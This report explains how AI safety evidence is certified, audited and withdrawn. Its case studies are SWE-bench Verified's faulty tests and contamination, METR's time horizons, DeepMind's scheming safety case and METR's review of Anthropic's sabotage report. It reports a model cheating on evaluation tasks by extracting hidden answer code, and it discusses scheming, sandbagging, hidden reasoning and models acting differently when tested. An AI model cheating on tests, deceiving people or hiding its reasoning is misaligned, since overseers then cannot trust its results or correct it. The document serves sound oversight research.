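# Safety certification of AI systems: how its evidence is audited, relied on and withdrawn

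## Evaluation assets, certificates and withdrawal

In safety certification, a named body examines a product against written requirements and then states, for people who have not examined it, that the product met them. Aviation authorities certify aircraft this way, and government agencies certify the security chips in identity cards. Both have issued certificates, and sometimes withdrawn them, for decades. Certification of AI is newer. Several companies now build general-purpose models that write software, operate other programs and find security holes, and the most capable of these are called frontier models. Someone has to decide whether to train, release or restrict such a model, and the evidence for that decision is currently a mixture of test scores, company reports and the opinions of outside experts.

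Some of that evidence will turn out to be wrong, and some will be correct at first but out of date a month later. An oversight body therefore needs a way to check it. The body also needs to know who may certify a system, who may withdraw that certification, what happens to decisions already made based on a bad test, and how to describe the remaining risk to whoever decides next.

### From a test to a decision

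The evidence starts with an *evaluation asset*, a reusable means of testing a system. It may be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them), a grader that marks the system's answers, a simulated environment for the system to act in, or a collection of prompts that testers wrote to break its safeguards. Somebody runs the asset on a particular system and gets a result, usually a number, which describes only how that system behaved on those tasks on that day. Somebody then draws a broader claim from the result, for example that the model cannot give serious help to a person attacking a power grid. The claim is used in a certificate, if there is one, or directly in a decision to release the model. *Reliance* is when people who took no part in these steps treat the certificate or the test result as grounds for their own decisions.

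*Verification artefacts* are the records people make when checking a system, such as test logs, reports and audit opinions. Outsiders who want to trace a decision to its origin have little other evidence. The most ambitious of these artefacts is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A hypothetical company wants to know whether its new model will refuse to help with attacks on water-treatment plants. Its engineers write 200 requests and a small program that counts a reply as a refusal if the first sentence contains an apology. The program counts 194 refusals, a rate of 97 per cent. The company's own rule allows release at 95 per cent or above, so it publishes the figure and releases the model. A water utility reads the figure and connects the model to its control-room software. An insurer reads it too and lowers the utility's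 premium. Some months later, a student reads the replies and finds 40 in which the model apologised and then explained the attack. The true count is 154 refusals, or 77 per cent, so under its own rule the company should not have released the model.

Nobody in this case lied, and everyone after the first step reasoned sensibly from the information they had. Fixing the grader takes an afternoon, but the remaining steps are harder. The company has to correct its claim and decide whether to withdraw the model. The utility and the insurer have to hear of the correction, but the company has no list of who read its report.

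Real graders are better than this one, but they also make mistakes. The British government's AI Security Institute describes its graders in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post published before February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Language models mark the answers using rubrics written by domain experts, and staff calibrate the marks against human scores. The institute still advises against basing strong claims on automated tests alone, partly because of grading errors.

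A claim can also fail when the result behind it was correct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for cases where somebody examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole. The developer may have tested its flagship product but not an internal tool with wider permissions. Even if the model stays the same, an engineer may relax a filter or switch on a new tool, so that the test describes a configuration nobody uses. Components that behave well separately may also behave badly together. Even if the 97 per cent had been accurate, it would have described a model answering questions in a chat window, while the utility had connected that model to a control room.

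### Who examines and who vouches

People use "tested", "audited" and "certified" almost interchangeably, but the differences determine how far a document can be relied on. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, first classifies the work by who does it. A first party provides the product or is itself being assessed. A consultant's work is still first-party if the provider controls the consultant. A second party has a user's interest in the product, as a purchaser does. ISO/IEC also put regulators who act for consumers in this group, though readers may think of regulators as neutral. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

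In a *self-declaration*, the provider itself states that its product meets the requirements. In a *third-party evaluation*, an outsider measures something and reports the result, with or without a pass mark. For example, an evaluator can report only that a model solved 12 of 40 hacking exercises. An *audit* needs requirements fixed beforehand. The auditor gathers information and judges how far the company or product meets them. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to check whether the company's own safety claims are true, and to see a good deal of non-public material when the company is a frontier developer. In *AI System Evaluations* (2024), the American telecommunications agency NTIA similarly says that an audit should at least be able to validate a developer's claims about performance, limitations and governance controls. Some people who wrote to the agency feared "audit-washing",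 in which weak criteria make a system look better than it is.

*Certification* goes a step beyond an audit because a third party issues a statement that the requirements are met. A *certificate* in this sense has a named issuer, a defined system, defined requirements and a date. ISO/IEC note that such a statement does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee. In *accreditation*, an authoritative body attests that the certifier itself is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work.

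One firm can sell several of these at once. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched three AI schemes, described in Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Under the first, a customer that wants its chatbot tested for correct and consistent answers receives an independent evaluation of the results. Under the second, a customer that submits a product's risk management receives a certificate that refers to two published frameworks, along with a mark to display. The third follows the procedure in EU law for high-risk biometric systems, but BSI does not yet have the official status to certify under that law, so for now the service only helps companies prepare. BSI also certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how a company manages its AI work, and that certificate is a finding about the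 company's management, not about how any one model behaves. A buyer who hears that a supplier has "BSI certification for AI" therefore learns very little without knowing which kind it is.

### Expiry, suspension and withdrawal

A certificate describes a system at a given time, so it has to end at some point. While it is in force, the issuer may carry out surveillance, which means repeating some of the checks to see whether the certificate's statement still holds. *Expiry* happens when the certificate's end date passes and nobody renews it, which implies no fault in the product. *Suspension* is a temporary halt while someone examines or fixes a problem. It may apply to only part of what the certificate covers, and the issuer can lift it. *Withdrawal* ends the certificate before its end date.

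Under ISO/IEC's definitions, only the body that issued a statement can suspend or withdraw it. A government that bans a product from sale ends a permission, but the certificate may remain formally valid. People commonly speak of suspending or withdrawing both permissions and certificates, which is harmless if they remember that the power to end a permission and the power to withdraw a certificate may belong to different people.

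The standard's examples of withdrawal are a product that no longer meets the requirements and a client who asks for the certificate to end. The water-plant model differs because it never met the requirements. An issuer could still have withdrawn a certificate for it, because the definition specifies who revokes the statement, not why. But withdrawal only stops new reliance, so it would not disconnect the model the utility has already connected or change the premium the insurer has already set.

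Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding carry *validity conditions*, stated assumptions that must stay true for the finding to hold. If a key assumption failed, the finding would lapse automatically, without a review. Somebody has to notice the failure, so they pair these conditions with automated monitoring of fast-changing parts of the system and fresh reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

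### What frontier models have instead of certificates

Most frontier models carry no formal certificate, so much of this vocabulary does not apply to them. In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models, as the law firm Alston & Bird explains in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Three months later, California passed two laws regulating AI auditors, but developers still need no audit to do business in the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The European Union requires third-party assessment before certain high-risk systems may go on sale. Notified bodies, which are private organisations authorised by member states, carry out these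 assessments. The requirement does not cover frontier models as a class.

The public body that tests many of these models has declined to certify them. The AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that its goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'", that it gave no warranty for its feedback and that it was not responsible for developers' release decisions. In its later post, it said the science was too new for independent evaluations to serve as certification.

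Outside scrutiny has increased since then, but it has not become certification. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside its laboratories, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Another, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, so it will be checking evaluation assets. Reports will follow, but ITPro's account mentions no pass mark or certificate. OpenAI and five other companies have also agreed in an accord with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.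 The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards, so it is unclear what the first audits will measure the companies against.

For now, other documents serve the certificate's purpose. The best known is the *system card*, a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Regulators also receive private periodic reports under newer rules in California, New York and the EU, which Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) discuss in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. California's law, SB 53, leaves companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this division of labour in *Trust but Verify*, arguing that the companies hold much of the expertise.

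Developers also set their own thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which they promise to add safeguards or hold a model back. These work like a certifier's requirements, except that the company both writes them and judges whether it has met them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the chipmaker NVIDIA as saying that it estimates the risk left after its controls, compares that with the initial risk and stores the data in its own model cards. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), getting different developers to apply such criteria consistently, so that outsiders can compare them, is still an unsolved problem, and safety cases for frontier AI are nascent.

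So it is often unclear what anyone could withdraw. A developer can correct its system card or rewrite its threshold. An outside evaluator can retract a report, but the model stays on the market if no permission depended on that report. The developer can take the model off the market, and a government with the legal power can order it to. In a mature certification scheme, withdrawing the certificate can trigger the other steps, but for AI systems each step may happen without the others.

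### Four questions for any assurance

Any of these documents, from a formal certificate to a paragraph in a system card, is an assurance to somebody. Four questions help establish what it is worth, whether it covers an airliner, a chip or a language model. Who issued it, and on what evidence? Who relied on it? Who could withdraw it, and what would trigger the withdrawal? What did decision-makers learn about the remaining risk?

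A certificate's issuer tends to lack either independence or access. The company knows the system best but has the most to gain from a good result, while outsiders without that conflict usually see too little. Government issuers have other problems. Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Meeting the standard marks a model as powerful, not as safe, and leads the government to ask for early access. Mingyan Liu objects, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that this leaves no outside expert in a position to catch errors, and she proposes federally funded research centres as assessors.

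Safety audits are meant to be relied on. Brundage and colleagues expect shared audits to spare each buyer, insurer and government agency the cost of its own investigation. The saving is real, but a mistake in a shared audit can affect all of them at once. Companies may also rely on audits for legal protection. Mondaq notes that under one of California's new laws, an audit can help a company limit its liability for harm.

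A fault in a benchmark, an accident, a government order or a change in the system might trigger withdrawal. The AI Security Institute lists changes that might call for new tests, including a new tool such as web search, extra training for a specialist field, and third-party software that draws new abilities out of an old model. None of these triggers matters much unless somebody has the power to act on it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argues that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools to back them up (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

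*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, including whatever the tests could not rule out. Information about what the tests could not rule out can easily fail to reach the person who decides. The institute's testers admitted that they had "a long way to go" before they could claim to draw out of a model everything a determined user might, so failing to find an ability does not show that the model lacks it. The water utility read only that the model refused 97 per cent of the time. It would have judged the risk better had it also known that six requests in 200 got through even on the company's own count, that a program had marked the responses by looking for apologies, and that nobody had tested the model inside a control room.

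## SWE-bench Verified: a benchmark used in safety assessments is found faulty

OpenAI found that SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had used to rate the risk of its own models, had faults comparable to those of the fictional water-plant grader. The benchmark is a set of 500 programming problems released in August 2024, and developers of frontier models routinely quoted their scores on it. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that many of the problems models most often failed had tests that rejected correct answers, and that every model it probed had been trained on at least some of the problems or answers.

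### Building and screening the benchmark

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, is built from resolved "issues" (bug reports and feature requests) in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each issue came with a human programmer's fix and tests for it. A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Others already passed and are run again to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

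The programmers wrote those tests to check their own fix, not other people's. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The reported fault was that the library ignored a setting called `copy`. The test required a warning with exact wording that the developers had settled on in a discussion the model could not read, so a model could repair the fault and still fail.

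OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the problems. Three developers graded each problem from 0 to 3 for how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any problem that received a 2 or 3 from even one of them, which eliminated 68.3 per cent. From the rest, it kept as many as possible of the problems that would take a programmer more than an hour, then added others at random to reach 500. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 16 per cent of the original benchmark and 33.2 per cent of the new one. An easier mix of problems may explain part of the rise, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the old benchmark had probably understated what models could do.

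### From a score to a risk rating

OpenAI needed an accurate SWE-bench figure for its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. The version in force at the time rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories, including autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place. In the 2024 announcement, OpenAI described SWE-bench as one of several evaluations for tracking the Medium level of autonomy.

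OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025) describes how the company rated the model's risk. Staff ran "indicator" evaluations, which map a test result to a possible risk level. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviewed them and decided the rating. It rated o3-mini Medium for autonomy, making it the first model to reach that level. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on SWE-bench Verified showed competence at well-specified coding tasks, "which elevates it to Medium".

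The launch candidate solved 39 per cent of the problems with Agentless, a publicly available program that organises a model's attempts. A slightly different pre-release version solved 61 per cent with OpenAI's internal tools. An older model, o1, had scored 48 per cent with Agentless without reaching Medium, so the Medium rating was presumably based on the 61 per cent result, although OpenAI did not say so explicitly.

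The Medium rating did not stop the release, though OpenAI gave it as one reason for strengthening safeguards. OpenAI would have withheld the model if it had still rated High after safeguards were applied. It ruled out a High rating because o3-mini did badly on tests of real machine-learning research. The model scored 0 per cent on one test, which involved reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI suspected that the model had misunderstood how to call its tools, so this part of the evidence against a High rating may have reflected the test's set-up more than the model's ability.

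### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether this was due to the models or the problems, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team checked every fault the engineers reported. Of the 138 problems, 59.4 per cent had faults in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

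In 35.5 per cent of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they enforced details of one solution. One problem was to improve a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses any other name crashes immediately. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide. One problem from a mathematics library describes a single fault, but its tests check all three faults that the programmer's original fix dealt with. A further 5.1 per cent had various other defects.

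All these problems had passed the 2024 screening, in which any one of three reviewers could have rejected them. Unlike the 2024 reviewers, the later reviewers knew that a capable model kept failing these problems, a sign that the problems might be faulty.

The second finding was *contamination*, which occurs when a model meets test material during training. The benchmark's code is public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the problem and the official solution, and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered. Because GPT-5 could have revealed the answer in its questions, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and staff then read them. Gemini reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line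 numbers, when given only a problem's identifier. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

These examples show that contamination happened. OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 problems each model had memorized, so outsiders cannot correct the scores for it.

### What a score above 84 per cent would suggest

The faulty problems make up 59.4 per cent of the 138, which is 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent. A model that scored 90 per cent would have passed at least 32 faulty problems, which would raise the suspicion that it had memorised what the tests required.

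That suspicion could be wrong. Some of the faulty problems are very hard rather than impossible, and a model might guess the name `get_annotation` because it is a natural name for the function. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting in Django, a web framework, that the problem did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew roughly which release had introduced the setting. OpenAI treats this as a sign of contamination, but a programmer who follows Django closely might know this too. The 84 per cent ceiling is also uncertain, because some of the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit may be faulty too.

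A model that scores below the ceiling may still have memorised some of the sound problems. If the best score at the time, 80.9 per cent, came entirely from sound problems, the leading model solved about 97 per cent of them. That could mean it was nearly perfect at this kind of work or that it had memorised many of the problems.

Narrow and wide tests reject correct work and so make a model look less capable than it is, which may lead its developer to apply too few safeguards, while contamination makes a model look more capable. The faulty tests can only have lowered o3-mini's score of 61 per cent, so they give no reason to think its Medium rating was too high. Contamination could have raised the score, and with it the rating, but OpenAI did not include o3-mini among the models it probed for contamination.

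### The replacement fails as well

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, in which it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. About five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

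An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of all 731. In parallel, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent of the total. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

Frontier models' scores on these tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A model scoring 80.3 per cent passes 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so that model must have passed at least 105 broken ones (56 on the agents' lower count of broken tasks). These passes may not all be due to memorisation, because the reviewers also counted a task as broken if its tests checked too little, and an incomplete fix can pass such tests. This fault can raise a model's score,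 and an audit that starts only from failed problems, as the February one did, is likely to miss it.

OpenAI acknowledged in the same report that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases and that it uses such results in decisions under the Preparedness Framework.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, uses a different instrument. It gives a model tasks of varying length, mostly in software, and records which ones the model completes. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it. The model's *50 per cent time horizon*, as METR defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve:

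P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

METR (2026) found that its fitting procedure mistakenly penalised large values of β, which made the fitted curves too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches the 50 per cent line at a longer task length. When METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent.

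Other reasonable choices change the result even more. When METR left out the tasks whose text and solutions are public, its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects that a handful of those tasks happened to suit the model. Contamination is another possible explanation, but Anthropic said it had not trained on them. The suite also has few long tasks. When METR (2026) released the current version, it included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

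In June 2026, METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended heavily on how cheating was scored (METR 2026). METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same standard agent program. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting the same attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval is so wide because hardly any evidence remains on several of the most informative long tasks.

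None of the three treatments is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An inspector would want to know which benchmarks those were and whether anyone had audited them. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information.

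### Whether anyone reopened the earlier assessments

Neither of OpenAI's published accounts of the two audits mentions o3-mini's rating or a reopened safety assessment. The page that introduced SWE-bench Verified still had no notice of the audit in June 2026. OpenAI may have reviewed the rating privately.

OpenAI had some excuse for not revisiting o3-mini's autonomy rating, because a new rating would have changed no current decision. By February 2026 the model was a year old, and a second version of the framework had replaced the one that produced its rating. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini lists the tracked categories under the second version as biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

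Old assessments can still support newer ones, however. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, relied on its earlier finding that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous. It argued that the new model was such an improvement, partly because its time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was on trend. That figure predates the March correction, and the report's summary still gave it in August 2026. The error is harmless here, because even a full 20 per cent cut would leave about 130 minutes, well inside METR's stated range of 75 to 350 minutes, and a shorter horizon suggests less risk. A one-line note in the report would have told readers that METR had checked this.

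### What an inspector should ask for

An inspector who receives a benchmark score as safety evidence should first ask for the exact version, including the list of problems. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for o3-mini, while the research organisation Epoch AI runs 484, and both report the result under the same name. The choice of problems can change the highest score a model can honestly achieve. If all 82 faulty problems are among OpenAI's 477, that maximum is 82.8 per cent, but if the 23 missing problems were all faulty, it is 87.6 per cent. METR's public page has a dated log of changes, including the March correction, and a benchmark's owner could easily keep a similar log.

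The next thing to establish is who wrote the tasks and tests, for what purpose, and who checked them. OpenAI helped to build SWE-bench Verified, used it to rate its own models and then audited it. It deserves credit for publishing results that exposed flaws in its earlier work, but an overseer should not have to depend on a developer to do so.

The benchmark should also come with an error rate, measured by reviewing a random sample of problems as well as the ones models fail. Such a review would catch tests that are too lenient as well as those that are too strict. Statistical care is rare in this field. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

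Contamination depends on the model as well as the benchmark, so the inspector has to check the particular model under assessment. The inspector can ask for the model's results on private and public tasks separately, as METR did with Opus 4.6, and treat a large gap as a reason to investigate.

Set-up records should state the model's version, the tools it had, the number of attempts and how cheating was treated. OpenAI noted in its 2024 announcement that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7 to 28.3 per cent depending on the software around it. Few published scores come with such records. Evaluation Cards, a public collection of reported results for thousands of models, fully documents the set-up for only about 3 per cent of its scores.

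The last item is a list of the decisions that cite the benchmark. A certifier of security chips similarly needs to know which other certificates depend on a chip. The developer is best placed to keep the list, because outsiders often cannot see which decisions used the benchmark. The podcast Latent Space remarked that the Preparedness Framework is not well understood outside OpenAI, in its introduction to an interview with the company's evaluation team about the end of SWE-bench Verified. The list for this benchmark would include o3-mini's autonomy rating. Whoever keeps it would also have to check whether the Medium autonomy rating in OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025), published less than a month later, relied on the same scores.

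## Google DeepMind's scheming safety case: outside reviewers examine the evidence

A safety case has to state which results support each conclusion, so it should make a faulty test easier to trace than a benchmark score alone does. In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case on *scheming* for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model schemes when it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, and DeepMind's researchers argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm in this way. Nearly a year later, six outside reviewers reported serious gaps in the argument (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*).

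### The argument from inability

A model with such unintended aims is *misaligned*. Nobody can yet read a model's aims directly, so it is very hard to prove that a model has no bad ones. DeepMind's researchers argued instead that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. In outline, they reasoned as follows:

1. Ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm, except perhaps those with an outstanding talent for concealment.
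2. The company oversees the model about as well as it oversees its employees, so a misaligned model would need the same talent, which the researchers call top human-level stealth.
3. The model would also need basic situational awareness, meaning some grasp of what it is, where it is running and who is watching.
4. Test results show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these two abilities.
5. It therefore cannot cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

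With H for severe harm, S for stealth and A for situational awareness, the core of the argument is:

H → (S and A); not S or not A; therefore not H.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The premise about the model's abilities rests on *proxy tasks*, simplified exercises meant to require the same skills as real sabotage. Five tested stealth, and others tested whether the model noticed and used facts about its own situation. DeepMind released the tests so others could run them.

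### Six reviewers working from published documents

The reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI and City St George's, University of London. Each worked about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They knew safety engineering, machine learning and AI testing, though some had not worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft of the review near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on what DeepMind had published, and they did not see any hazard analysis behind it.

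Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle too early on one person's view. The reviewers then applied Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering that divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence. At every step they looked for *defeaters*, reasons the step might fail. They also wrote counter-cases arguing that the evidence did not justify deployment. They tried to show that the system was unsafe because a developer's own staff tend to look for support for their conclusion.

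### The gaps they found

Barrett and colleagues had trouble establishing what the case covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind also had not specified whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools and memory. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or use by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

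The reviewers also disputed the premise that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. Faulty software has caused such harm without anyone needing to conceal anything. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

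Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a clear counterexample. Both were accidents, while DeepMind's case is about deliberate sabotage, but the objection to the premise still holds, because if careless employees can cause severe harm under ordinary oversight, a malicious one presumably can too. DeepMind described its support for the premise as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short comparison between models and employees. A model works faster than an employee, may run as many copies that share the same flaw, and can produce more than anyone has time to check.

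The reviewers judged that two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two gave weak evidence against it. In one of the tests that counted against the claim, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without being detected, although the reviewers thought this measured persuasion more than stealth. For each body of evidence, they asked how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness.

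Part of the problem is *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A model that does not notice its situation gets the same score as one that notices but does nothing about it. DeepMind offered no evidence to rule out sandbagging.

Testing also has a statistical limit. The reviewers note that engineers of systems capable of severe harm usually have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. After *n* independent, realistic trials without a failure, an assessor can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion trials. No AI developer runs that many realistic sabotage tests, so a case for a high-risk system also needs other evidence, including how the company controls changes and whether its safety staff can stop a release.

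### How long the case was meant to last

DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successors of the tested models within four months. The reviewers found no measurable basis for that period. They were especially worried because planning, understanding other people's beliefs and awareness of one's situation all make a model more useful, so DeepMind is working to improve abilities that its safety case depends on the models lacking.

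The outside reviewers recommend that developers justify how long a safety case remains valid and state what would invalidate it. A new model version, a jump in capability or a wider deployment should prompt a reassessment, and the limits that trigger it should be measurable. They also want developers to give reviewers the hazard log (a list of what could go wrong, with causes, consequences and severity), the targets for reducing each risk and an estimate of the remaining risk. If some of this is secret, the developer should acknowledge that it exists and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access.

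The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, which may have been too strict. DeepMind cited the safety case in Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card but described its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety framework, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the case to approve the model. If the case was a research sketch, many of its gaps are forgivable. The review is dated April 2026, about seven months after the four-month period ended, so it came too late to affect the original decision.

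### METR's review of Anthropic's report

METR had much better access when it reviewed a similar document from Anthropic. Anthropic argued that sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a later catastrophe. Its main reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) avoids the term "safety case" because it estimates the existing risk rather than claiming that a fixed limit has been met.

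For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a draft internal review and samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to look less capable than it was. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic called for volunteers, and METR interviewed one, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models.

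METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. AI developers often read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide its reasoning without changing its behaviour. Anthropic first told METR that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that it might not have been. Reviewers who saw only the published report would probably have had no reason to ask.

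Anthropic redacted a few technical details and marked where it had done so. METR considered the redactions reasonable but found that those about differences between models mattered to its conclusions. It persuaded Anthropic to publish a summary of what they covered. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could also review METR's text before publication, but METR says the company made no changes.

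METR graded its disagreements by whether they threatened the report's conclusion. An early draft had 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic's revisions, 9 minor and 3 significant ones remained, none of which METR judged critical. METR thought that Opus 4 might pursue a bad aim without writing any reasoning about it, and that Anthropic had underestimated *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise a test, which could make its behaviour in tests misleading. Anthropic had also not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

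The review probably could not have changed a decision, since Anthropic had already released both models and described the exercise as practice for future obligations. But Bowman and colleagues credit the drafting and the two reviews with helping to change how Anthropic trains its models, so the exercise may have affected later decisions. Reviewing after release can also raise a reviewer's confidence. In its review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident in its conclusion without the weeks of public use that had passed without a major incident. Someone deciding whether to release the model would not have had that evidence.

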